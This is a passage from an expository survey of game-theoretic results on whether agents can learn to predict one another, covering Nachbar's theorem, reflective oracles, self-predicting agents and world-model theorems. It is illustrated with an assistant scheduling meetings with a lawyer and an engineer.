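*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a short argument that no belief can cover every strategy the lawyer might use, even though the condition allows the probability to be as small as one likes. Whatever method the assistant uses to predict him, the lawyer could come in the morning for certain whenever the method gives the morning a probability of one half or less, and otherwise come in the afternoon for certain. The method's probability for the morning would then be off by at least one half every day. The assistant therefore has to limit itself to some set of strategies that it can learn to predict.

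Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, considers three properties that one would like such sets to have:

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to predict the other.
- **Consistency.** Each player's set contains a best response to that player's belief, or something very close to one.
- **Diversity.** The sets don't quietly assume the coordination that learning is supposed to explain. If they contain a strategy, they also contain simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with the actions relabelled. For every strategy that randomises, they contain a similar one that does not.

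Nachbar proves that for a large class of games, no beliefs have all three.

The earlier paper gives an example that can be checked by hand. Suppose the assistant and the lawyer each believe that the other always picks the morning, always picks the afternoon, or tosses a coin every day, and give each possibility some probability. This set is learnable and diverse, but none of the three strategies is a best response. The assistant does better by noting when the lawyer is in on the first day and calling at that time from then on, and the lawyer does better by noting when the assistant calls on the first day and staying away at that time from then on.

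Now suppose the first call is in the morning and reaches him. From the second day on, the assistant calls every morning and he comes in every afternoon. Because the assistant has seen him in at both times, it concludes that he must be choosing by coin toss. That would make both times equally good, so it has no reason to change when it calls. It will miss him every day forever, attributing each miss to bad luck.

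A larger set of strategies doesn't solve the problem. If each player believes that the other remembers at most the last ten days, each player's best response requires remembering more than ten.

The general proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any assistant strategy that doesn't randomise, the lawyer has a strategy that goes through the same steps and then does the opposite, so the assistant never reaches him. This twin is no more complicated than the original, so diverse sets that contain one contain the other. If the sets are also learnable, an assistant facing the twin would come to predict that it will miss him every day. But it could reach him half the time by tossing a coin, so its strategy cannot have been a best response. This is true of every non-randomising strategy in its set. No randomising strategy in the set can be a best response either, because every non-randomising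 strategy it mixes together would then also be one, and diversity puts at least one of those in the set.

The theorem applies to matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, however patient the players are. If the players are impatient enough, it applies to every game in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. It does not apply to an impatient player of the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting every time is a best response to any belief about the opponent. The theorem still holds if players settle for a nearly best response.

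The theorem is about which beliefs players can justify in advance, but some learners do well with beliefs they can't justify. In fictitious play, an old model of learning, each player assumes that the other picks actions at random with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from past play, and chooses the best response. Both players are wrong, because each is adapting to the other. Yet *Belief Learning* reports that a variant in which players choose only approximately best responses converges to approximate equilibrium in all zero-sum games and in all games where the players' interests coincide.

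### How a correct prediction undoes itself

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether less diverse beliefs or non-Bayesian learning would let both players predict each other. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young put no restrictions on the players' beliefs or on how they learn from each other's actions. Instead, they change the game of matching pennies by adding a small random amount, positive or negative, to each payoff before play begins. The amounts then stay fixed, and each player knows only their own.

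Suppose the lawyer likes quiet mornings, so he gets 1.02 points instead of 1 for a morning at his desk when the assistant calls in the afternoon. If he gives a morning call a probability of one half, coming in the morning is worth 0.5 × 1.02 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.01 points to him and coming in the afternoon is worth 0. A strictly rational lawyer will then come in the morning for certain. He will toss a coin only if the two options are worth exactly the same, which happens when he gives a morning call a probability of 2.02/4.02, or about 0.5025.

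His prediction will almost certainly never equal that number exactly. He bases it on the record so far, and only finitely many records are possible after any given number of days, so he can make only finitely many different predictions. His bonus comes from a continuous range, so the probability that it makes him indifferent at one of those predictions is zero, even over all the days of an endless game. The same holds for the assistant, so if neither looks beyond the current day, both make a definite choice every time.

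The lawyer and the assistant cannot both predict each other well if each makes a definite choice. Suppose the lawyer is certain to come in the morning. If the assistant predicts this, it will certainly call in the morning. But if the lawyer predicts that call, he will come in the afternoon, and the assistant's prediction will be wrong. So every day at least one of them assigns a substantial probability to something the other is certain not to do.

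Foster and Young show that players who plan ahead cannot avoid this by settling into an elaborate pattern. Suppose that both players predict well for a long stretch. Each can guarantee an average of about zero by tossing a coin, and since one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, neither can expect much more than zero. But if either were nearly certain to pick one action, the other would predict it and expect a clear gain. So both must randomise throughout the stretch. A player who randomises like this must be indifferent between, for example, choosing the morning every day of the stretch and choosing the afternoon every day, and the probability that the payoffs make this exactly true is zero.

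They conclude that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's next-day predictions doesn't go to zero. Play also fails to approach an equilibrium.

The result depends on players changing their behaviour for even the smallest gain. A lawyer who didn't care about 0.01 points could toss a coin every day, and the assistant could easily predict his probabilities. The result also concerns only the players' own predictions, and an outsider may still find regularities. For example, under fictitious play, the long-run frequencies in matching pennies approach one half.

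Failing to predict the lawyer need not cost the assistant much either, since it can still secure an even chance by tossing a coin.

### Partners who adapt

Choosing at random works much less well with a partner. Suppose that each week the assistant books one of ten hours and the engineer keeps one of the same ten free, without telling each other which. They both score 1 if the hours match and 0 if not. If the assistant chooses at random, it scores 0.1 on average, when 1 is possible. It seems the assistant should be able to do better by learning what the engineer does, since he also wants the hours to match.

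In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show that an agent cannot always learn to cooperate with a partner that adapts to it. They measure the agent's regret by comparing what it earns with what it would have earned by following the best fixed action from the beginning, taking into account how the partner would have reacted. Part of the difficulty is that a partner may not forgive mistakes. If the engineer gives up forever after one wrong booking, the assistant may lose the chance to cooperate before it has learned anything. They therefore consider only forgiving partners. With such a partner, whatever the assistant has done so far, if it commits to one hour from now on, its long-run average reward will be the same as if it had chosen that hour from the start.

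Even this isn't enough. An assistant might experiment for a while and then settle on one hour. The engineer could choose hours at random until the assistant has almost certainly settled. From then on, he would join the assistant if it had settled on the hour it was least likely to pick, and otherwise keep choosing at random. The assistant had at most a one in ten chance of settling on that hour, so its average score is at most about 0.2. It would have scored close to 1 by booking that hour all along.

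If an assistant never stops experimenting, the engineer can work out how long it is likely to stay with an hour before trying another, behave randomly for that long, and only then join it. The assistant could have succeeded by staying with any hour, but it almost always leaves too early and scores about 0.1. For assistants that decide at random whether to settle or keep experimenting, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments to prove that, with ten hours to choose from, the engineer can always cause a regret of at least about 0.32. As the number of hours grows, this bound approaches one half.

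No real engineer would behave like this, and doing so would require knowing the assistant's algorithm. For some algorithms, the strategy might not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable forgiving partner. But sensible partners can cause a milder form of the problem. If the engineer uses fictitious play, he keeps free whichever hour the assistant has booked most often. After a hundred weeks at nine o'clock, the assistant would have to book ten o'clock more than a hundred times before he moved. If it tried ten o'clock for only a month, it would wrongly conclude that the hour doesn't suit him. The longer they have worked together, the longer an experiment has to last, so methods that assume a fixed trial period can fail.

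Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only for a reason. The engineer might use the simplest strategy that is a best response to what he believes about the assistant, or he might reason only a limited number of steps about what it thinks of him. They leave finding algorithms with guarantees under such assumptions to future work. The section on how people model each other covers how many steps people really take.

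### Learning only what a sensible player would do

Nachbar's evil twin looks odd in a game between partners, because an engineer who always kept free an hour that the assistant hadn't booked would hurt himself as much as the assistant. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players don't need to be able to learn such behaviour, only to predict the play that results when both respond optimally to their beliefs.

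With this weaker requirement, the conflict between learning and optimising disappears in many coordination games. In one of Norman's examples, the players choose from the same actions and are in equilibrium exactly when their choices match. Each knows that the other's strategy depends on at most some fixed number of past rounds, and initially treats all such strategies alike. If that number is large enough, nearly optimal players can learn to predict each other, and their play approaches an equilibrium. The players must know the limit on memory, because a strategy without such a limit could keep producing new behaviour indefinitely.

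This is consistent with Loftin and Oliehoek, because their engineer can follow any forgiving strategy, including one that no sensible belief would justify, whereas Norman's players both optimise and hold beliefs that give some weight to what the other is doing. The reply fails in matching pennies because the evil twin acts in his own interest in that game. Norman calls him an "evil genius" and finds that impatient players still cannot meet all the conditions in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors. Two agents that try to predict each other are therefore more likely to succeed if they want the same thing.

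Another approach is to give up on complete models. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Formally, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set. For example, "The lawyer is never in on Friday mornings" is a hypothesis that assumes nothing about other days. It can be true even if the lawyer is much more complicated than the assistant, so the assistant can include a true partial hypothesis far more easily than a true complete one.

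In matching pennies, an agent that assumes nothing about its opponent will toss a coin, and it can't expect to do much better. In the engineer's game, the same caution secures a payoff of only 0.1. A partial model is therefore useful to the extent that it captures the regularities that a good action depends on. The theory doesn't guarantee that a small learner will find those regularities in a complicated partner's behavior.

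### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues address the original problem directly. They construct a large class of strategies in which players can assign positive probability to each other's strategies and still respond optimally. If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither will ever finish. To avoid this, Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

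Each question specifies a program, an input and a threshold *p*, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. If the true probability is higher than *p*, the oracle must return yes. If it is lower, it must return no. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may return either answer, at random, with whatever odds it likes. (For programs that may never finish, it can assign the missing probability to either output.)

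Allowing the oracle to randomise prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be false. Always returning no fails in the same way. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the threshold at which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

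The same reasoning settles the contest over the telephone. Suppose the assistant asks the oracle whether the lawyer will be in during the morning with probability greater than one half, and calls at whichever time the answer favours. The lawyer asks the corresponding question about the assistant and does the opposite. A definite answer to either question leads to a contradiction, as in the circle at the start of this section. The oracle can be consistent only if it answers both questions at random with even odds, so the assistant and the lawyer each pick the morning half the time. This is the Nash equilibrium, and neither of them had to randomise deliberately. If the lawyer had his bonus of 0.02 and compared the value of his two options, the oracle's odds would shift so that the assistant called in the morning with probability 0.5025, which makes the lawyer exactly indifferent between them.

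To obtain a grain of truth, Leike and colleagues consider all the programs that can use the oracle, which include every ordinary computable strategy. These programs can be listed, so a player can give each one some positive probability. A program with the oracle can predict using the resulting mixture. It can also respond optimally to the mixture by asking the oracle whether one action has a higher expected value than another and following the answer. The best response to a belief about these programs is therefore one of these programs, so other players can give it positive probability too.

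This is compatible with the impossibility theorems. The class is learnable and contains best responses, so by Nachbar's theorem it must fail the diversity condition. It seems to fail the requirement that every randomising strategy has a similar one that doesn't randomise. Leike and colleagues note that although an optimal strategy that never randomises always exists, a program with the oracle typically can't compute it. Foster and Young's theorem is about payoffs from a continuous range, where no player can give positive probability to the other's exact payoffs. A list of programs is countable, so a player can give every program on it positive probability.

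No computer program can be a reflective oracle, but one can approximate it. The procedure goes through a list of all questions, and at stage *k* it holds provisional answers to the first *k*, each a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs those questions are about for *k* steps to check that the answers are consistent so far. Then it extends them to the next question with finer precision, and goes back to change earlier answers if no consistent extension exists. Every answer eventually stays as close as one likes to its final value, but nobody can know when it has reached that point, which is why the oracle is only "limit computable".

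Players who don't know what game they are in can also get stuck playing badly, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players of matching pennies who each believe that departing from a fixed routine will very probably end all future reward. One repeats a pattern of two heads and a tail, the other always plays heads, and the first wins two rounds in three forever. The second could do better, but its belief keeps it from trying anything else. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. A player using it picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. These random choices provide enough exploration for the players to learn, and the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches one.

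Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), including Leike and Taylor, corrected and extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They write that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, while Kalai and Lehrer had asked about ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. The 2024 paper proves that such players, with beliefs about the class of oracle-using strategies, converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. It also covers any computable game with several players, including games where each player sees only part of what happens, and gives a full proof that Thompson sampling converges when the game is unknown.

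### Agents that predict themselves

In the standard theory, an agent predicts what it will observe and chooses its actions freely. But other agents are predicting those actions, so the agent may need beliefs about its own future behaviour to predict those agents well. Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to this problem, constructing an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own policy and uses those beliefs instead of planning ahead.

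In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed a theory of embedded agents centred on self-prediction. Their agents are Bayesian learners that treat themselves as part of the world and predict both their observations and their own actions. They start out uncertain about themselves as well as everything else. If another agent may be running a similar algorithm, what an agent learns about its own behaviour is also evidence about the other's behaviour.

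An agent's choice can change if it thinks the other agent is running the same program. Suppose that two assistants play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An assistant that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. Now suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the other is running the same program and will make the same choice, and a 10% chance that the other will defect regardless. It then expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents that model themselves as part of the world can reach forms of cooperation that are unavailable to agents that treat themselves as separate from it. They also show that idealised versions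 of these agents can form consistent predictions of each other to any depth of "I think that you think".

Whether an agent should count its own choice as evidence in this way is a long-standing dispute in decision theory. The cooperation also depends on real similarity between the agents. An assistant has little reason to think that the lawyer will do whatever it does. (Later experiments put this kind of prediction to work in trained agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, and the section on agents trained in games describes them.)

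### Equal agents and unequal ones

The positive results remove one reason to think that agents can't fully model each other. They show that mutual prediction need not lead to a contradiction or an infinite regress, even if every agent is as complex as the others. This answers a version of Sutton's argument that rests only on other minds being as complicated as one's own.

But the agents in these proofs have resources that no real agent has. Each considers every program that can use the oracle, and all of them consult the same oracle. Sharing an oracle matters most in games with several equilibria. If any of ten meeting hours would be an equilibrium for the engineer and the assistant, a shared oracle would lead both to the same hour, but two separately built approximations might lead them to different ones. The theorems also set no useful limit on how long learning takes. An agent may have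 to wait arbitrarily long for its approximate oracle to settle, so it may not be ready in time to schedule a meeting this week.

The agents are also equally powerful. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, but with the oracle, equal power is enough. A small learner among larger ones is less powerful than its environment. If the sales manager's assistant is ten times as large, its strategy may depend on more of the past than the smaller assistant can store or on calculations that it can't finish. The smaller assistant then can't represent the larger one's strategy, so its belief has no grain of truth and Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee doesn't apply. It may still predict well if some simpler strategy is close enough to the real one, but these theorems don't establish how often that happens.

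The impossibility results also leave open what happens to the smaller assistant, since they concern players who can compute exact best responses or partners who exploit every detail of the learner's algorithm. The outcome probably depends more on the larger assistant's goals. If the two are opponents, the larger one might predict and exploit the smaller, though the results on finite automata suggest that even a much larger machine has trouble exploiting one that hides its rules by choosing at random. If they are partners, the larger one can do most of the adapting. For instance, it could always keep ten o'clock free and tell the smaller assistant so, which would then need to know only the hour.

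## What a good decision needs to know about another agent

Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, regardless of earlier rounds. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. A player who picks the three moves with equal probability averages 0 against this opponent and doesn't need to know anything about him. A player who always picks paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. To choose paper, the player needs to know only how often the opponent makes each move, not what he is thinking.

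Predicting another agent exactly can take a great deal of memory, and two agents trying to predict each other may never succeed. How much these limits matter depends on how much of the prediction an agent needs to make a good decision.

### A guarantee that needs no model

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which shows that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value. One player can randomise in a way that earns at least this value on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can randomise in a way that stops the player from averaging more. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and a player can secure it by choosing each move with equal probability, because they are then equally likely to win, lose or tie whatever the opponent picks. The guarantee holds even if the opponent is far more intelligent and knows the player's strategy,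 as long as the opponent can't see each random choice in advance. Poker programs that play near-equilibrium strategies rely on the same guarantee.

By playing safe, the player gives up the 0.25 points a round that paper could have earned. A compromise is to play paper in one round out of ten and mix equally among rock, paper and scissors in the rest. This earns an average of 0.025 a round against the opponent described above. If he turns out to be cleverer and always answers with scissors, it loses an average of 0.1 a round, whereas always playing paper would lose 1.

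The guarantee is worth much less outside contests between two players. When the engineer and the assistant wanted the same hour, choosing at random secured only a tenth of what was possible. With three players, two can coordinate against the third. The player also has to know the rules and payoffs and find the right mixture. Finding it can take a lot of computation in a large game, though none of that computation goes into modelling the opponent's mind.

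### Differences that an agent can ignore

An opponent who keeps repeating rock, paper, rock, scissors plays each move as often as the one who chooses at random. Always playing paper earns 0.25 against him too, but a player who notices the cycle can win every round. Two models of an opponent are therefore behaviourally equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for his next move after every possible history of both players' moves. Matching frequencies are enough only when each move is independent of the earlier ones.

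Researchers have used behavioural equivalence to shrink a very large set of possible models of other agents. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which an agent acts on a belief about a state it can't see. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) extended this to the interactive POMDP, where the hidden state also includes models of the other agents, which can contain beliefs about the first agent and about its beliefs. The two researchers found that solutions to interactive POMDPs are at least as good as comparable solutions to ordinary ones, and usually better, because richer models of others give better predictions. But there are infinitely many possible models, because beliefs vary continuously and can be nested to any depth.

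Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) made the problem finite by grouping behaviourally equivalent models, and illustrated the method with a multi-agent version of the tiger problem. In the usual single-agent version, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. It gains 10 for opening the door with the gold, loses 100 for opening the other, and loses 1 for listening for a growl. If the agent has one move left, listening is best unless it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Someone predicting that move can therefore sort the agent's infinitely many possible beliefs into three groups, according to whether they lead it to open the left door, open the right door or listen. With two moves left, a plan consists of a move now and a later move for each of the two growls the agent might hear, so there are at most 27 plans. With three moves left, there are at most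 2,187.

The grouping loses nothing, but finding the groups takes work because one has to know what an agent with each model would do. Exact solutions are still feasible only for simple problems. In *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models*, Zeng, Doshi and colleagues reduce the work by comparing parts of policies and also look for models that are only approximately equivalent.

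An agent can often ignore differences in behaviour as well. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, start from an agent that has a full list of the types another agent might be and maintains a belief about which one it is facing. Such a list makes the beliefs accurate but expensive to maintain. They shorten it by considering what the agent will use the beliefs for, and describe three ways to merge models:

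- The agent merges models that lead to the same behaviour in the context of its own decision.
- It merges models that may predict different behaviour but lead to outcomes it likes equally well.
- It merges models when confusing them would cost it less than a fixed amount.

Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player isn't sure whether the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, or 40%, 30% and 30%. Paper earns an average of 0.25 a round in the first case and 0.1 in the second, but it is the best move in both, so confusing the two doesn't lower the player's score. Paper is the best reply to any independent random opponent who plays rock at least a third of the time and scissors at most a third of the time, so the player needs to know only those two facts. If the frequencies were 30%, 35% and 35%, paper would lose 0.05 a round, while scissors would earn 0.05. Merging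 this opponent with the others would lower the player's average score by up to 0.1 a round, which the player might accept in return for a simpler model. Pynadath and Marsella claim that their approach can shrink the list of models drastically without any loss of performance, and they demonstrate it in a social simulation.

Influence-based abstraction, developed by Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, applies a similar idea to the agent's surroundings. It divides the world into a local part, which contains everything the agent observes or gets rewarded for, and the rest, which affects the local part only through certain variables. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the agent can respond optimally as long as it knows the probability of those variables at each step, given what has happened locally so far. The sales manager's clients, commission and temper matter to the assistant only because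 they affect whether he cancels. If the chance of that depended only on the hour of the working week, the assistant could replace its entire model of his mind with forty probabilities and make equally good decisions.

The chance that the sales manager will cancel usually depends on more than the hour. Each cancellation is evidence about how demanding his clients are at the moment, so the probability of the next one may depend on the whole record. Calculating it exactly can be as hard as modelling everything the abstraction was supposed to leave out. The probabilities also go out of date if he adapts to the assistant.

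Value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives a test for a whole world model. The test uses a set of policies and a set of value functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. Two models are value equivalent if, from every state and for every policy and function in the sets, they agree on the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the lawyer leaves a meeting pleased or annoyed with equal probability, and these outcomes have values of 10 and 0. A model in which he always leaves indifferent, with a value of 5, passes the test although its prediction is never right. Now add a function that is 1 if he is pleased and 0 otherwise. The model fails because it gives this function an expected value of 0, when the true expected value is one half. Fewer models pass as the sets grow, and if the sets contain every policy and every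 function, only the true model passes.

### A simple agent in a complicated world

These results describe what an agent could leave out if it already knew enough to choose, but a learner starts without that knowledge. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) presents a simple learner and proves a bound on its regret in any environment with finitely many actions and observations. The next observation may depend on everything that has happened, so the environment can contain other agents that remember, learn and scheme.

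The learner's agent state includes a summary of its situation, which has *S* possible values and which a fixed rule updates after each observation. For every combination of a summary and one of its *A* actions, it keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow. The estimates start too high, which makes it try everything, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. It also plans further ahead as it gains experience. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its regret after *T* steps, compared with the best possible average reward, is at most

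(120√(*SA* log(2*T*²)) + 5*τ*) *T*^(4/5) + 4Δ*T* + (54*SA* + 18 log *T*) *T*^(1/5) + 2*τ*⁵.

Here *τ* is the reward averaging time of the best policy that uses only the summary. It measures how long one has to run the policy to find out how good it is. Formally, after any history, the policy's expected average reward over the next *T* steps must be within *τ*/*T* of its long-run average. Δ is the distortion, the most that an action's value can differ between two histories with the same summary, assuming the best possible play afterwards and a planning horizon of at least *τ*.

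Dividing by *T* gives the average loss per step, and every term except 4Δ then shrinks to zero as *T* grows. If the summary contains everything that affects the value of the assistant's actions, the assistant will eventually do as well as possible, however complicated the five people are. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states in the environment or on how long it would take to evaluate the best policy, which could be forever. Dong and colleagues prove a similar bound relative to all policies with averaging times up to any chosen limit, so over time the learner can compete with policies that take longer to assess.

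But a poor summary limits the learner permanently. Suppose a meeting at ten is worth 0.9 when the sales manager has no client in town and 0.2 when he has one, and today's choice doesn't affect later days. If the assistant's summary leaves out the client, the distortion Δ is at least 0.7. The bound, 4Δ, then allows an average loss of at least 2.8, which guarantees nothing because rewards never exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the distortion is below a quarter. Better analysis could reduce the factor of 4 but not eliminate the loss, because Dong and colleagues show that in some environments even the best policy based on the summary falls short of the best possible average reward by at least Δ.

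The averaging time can also make the guarantee empty when the environment contains a partner who adapts. The engineer who kept free whichever hour the assistant had booked most often could take arbitrarily long to switch after the assistant began booking a new hour. A policy of always booking the new hour therefore has no finite *τ*, and the theorem gives no guarantee relative to that policy. A partner who gives up forever after one mistake causes the same problem.

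In an example by Dong and colleagues, an agent runs a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service costs the agent nothing and has an even chance of finishing at each step, while fast service costs $0.50 and takes one step. Arrivals depend on the station's reputation, which is the longest service time among the last dozen customers. If all twelve took one step, a new customer arrives as soon as the last one leaves. If even one took two steps, the chance of an arrival at each step falls to about 10%. Always giving fast service earns $0.50 a step, compared with about $0.09 for always giving slow service.

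The learner's summary is a single bit recording whether a customer is present. In simulations, the learner still discovered that fast service earns more, and its income rose well above what slow service brings in. Two less exploratory agents stayed with slow service forever. One estimated the arrival rate and assumed it was fixed. The other tried giving fast service slightly more often, but this brought hardly any more customers, because at least one of the last dozen customers had almost always had to wait.

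The learner succeeded without representing the customers, their opinions or even the station's recent record. The theorem doesn't explain this success because the distortion is very large. The one-bit summary is the same whether the station's reputation is good or bad, but after one slow service the station has to serve twelve more customers quickly to recover its reputation, which takes about 120 steps and costs it more than $50 in lost profit. The learner does well because fast service is the best choice with either reputation, so the difference in value does no harm here.

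The bound is also very loose. For two summaries and two actions, its first term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps have passed. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are too weak to predict real performance, and their simulated agent needed faster schedules than those in the proof to learn in a reasonable time. The theorem also takes the summary's update rule as given, but for an assistant among people, much of the problem is choosing what to remember about them.

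### Agents that are good at many goals

The service station had one goal, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can be given any of a large set of goals. They prove that the agent's choices reveal how its environment works. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state never change. A goal is either a sequence of steps that the agent must complete in order, such as reaching one state and then another, or a set of such sequences, any one of which is enough. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. They also assume that, for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

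Let *p* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate of *p* whose error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The procedure offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose that, when a client is visiting, the sales manager accepts a proposed meeting with probability 0.35. The assistant's goal is to make him accept either at most *k* of the next 20 such proposals or more than *k*. It must commit to one outcome with its first action, before making any proposals. If *k* is 0, a good agent commits to "more than *k*", and if *k* is 20, it commits to "at most *k*". An ideal agent switches between *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, because the manager accepts more than six proposals with probability 0.58 and more than seven with probability 0.40. Dividing the switching point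 by 20 puts his acceptance probability between 0.30 and 0.35. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a model of the whole environment.

For *p* = 0.35 and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 100 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,000. Even an agent that often fails must have learned a lot if it keeps to its bound on very long goals. But an agent can be ignorant of rare events. If *p* is one in a thousand, the error bound at a depth of 100 is nearly five times *p* itself, so the agent need not know whether the event can happen at all. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, these probabilities can't be usefully bounded from its choices.

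They tested a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell at about the rate in the theorem as the depth of the goals the agents could handle increased.

The result shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct its environment but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not that the agent has a separate model inside it or uses one to plan. In this setting, the agent also has to commit before trying anything. An assistant that can ask the sales manager first needs to know much less in advance.

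Their proof covered only agents that don't randomise and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed both restrictions. Randomising makes the estimate worse, because an agent that is only slightly better off with one goal can divide its choices between the two. In the example with 20 proposals and *δ* = 0.2, the agent must favour "more than *k*" for *k* up to 5 and "at most *k*" from 8 onwards, but it can do either in between. The proof also needs *δ* to be below one half, because otherwise the agent could toss a coin between the two goals every time and its choices would reveal nothing.

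Cifuentes also shows that much simpler choices are enough for agents that don't randomise. One can ask the assistant to choose between two acceptances in a row and some number of refusals in a row. If *p* = 0.35, two acceptances have a probability of 0.1225, which is more than the 0.116 for five refusals but less than the 0.179 for four. Each such choice narrows the range for *p*, and the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*.

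Whether the extension to hidden states applies directly to other minds depends on how the goals are stated. The goals refer to the true states, even if the agent can't observe them. For example, the assistant's goal might be that the lawyer becomes annoyed either in at most six of the next 20 meetings or in more than six, when nobody can see whether he is annoyed. In the proof, the agent commits to one alternative and then acts at random until the required number of attempts have happened, possibly without ever knowing that it has succeeded. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely. Acting at random works because there is no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

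An agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe may not need to know the hidden states at all. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on how the states change. Cifuentes leaves open how much one could, in general, recover from an agent with such goals.

### What an agent's memory must distinguish

In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Nayebi uses goals about observations. In the paper's main setting, a test specifies a series of actions and an event the agent might observe as a result, such as "propose nine o'clock, and the engineer accepts". The agent bets on whether the event will happen. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's average regret over some distribution of tests is low, not that it does well on every goal.

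A wrong bet lowers the agent's chance of winning more when the event's probability is further from one half. Let *m* be this distance and *w* the probability that the agent makes the wrong bet. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, is *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*). If the agent always bets wrongly, its regret is 0.89 for an event with a probability of 0.9 and 0.08 for one with a probability of 0.52. An agent with low average regret must therefore be right about most events that are clearly likely or unlikely, but can be wrong about those close to a coin toss.

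The same reasoning shows what an agent has to remember. Suppose the engineer accepts nine o'clock with probability 0.1 in term time and 0.9 in the school holidays, and the assistant's latest observation is an empty calendar in both cases. If the assistant's memory doesn't distinguish the two, it must bet the same way in both, or randomise with the same probabilities. If the two cases are equally common, it wins half its bets when it could have won 90%, and its average regret is 0.44. Nayebi proves a general version of this bound, so an agent with lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes such cases.

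Bets at even odds don't reveal the probabilities behind them. Nayebi constructs two environments in which an optimal agent makes the same bets although the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, one can repeatedly let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery, with a different known chance of winning the lottery each time. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the average squared error is at most 0.0025, so the typical error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, the typical error can be as large as 0.15.

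### Whether these theorems require a model of other minds

An agent that passes Nayebi's tests must distinguish term time from the holidays, but it needn't know that the engineer has a daughter. It could record the month, the number of children on the street or his recent replies, as long as the record separates the cases that call for different bets. Two behaviourally equivalent models of him give every test the same probability, so even an agent that passes every test needn't tell them apart. Nayebi makes the general point that a theorem of this kind can't show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

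Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't require more, because it assumes the agent can see the whole state. If the state includes the engineer's thoughts, the theorem is about an agent that can read his mind. If it includes only his visible behaviour, the theorem's assumptions fail, because that behaviour usually also depends on his hidden thoughts. They also fail if he learns, since the probabilities then change, or if he can resign permanently. Cifuentes's version covers hidden thoughts, but only for an agent that succeeds at goals about them.

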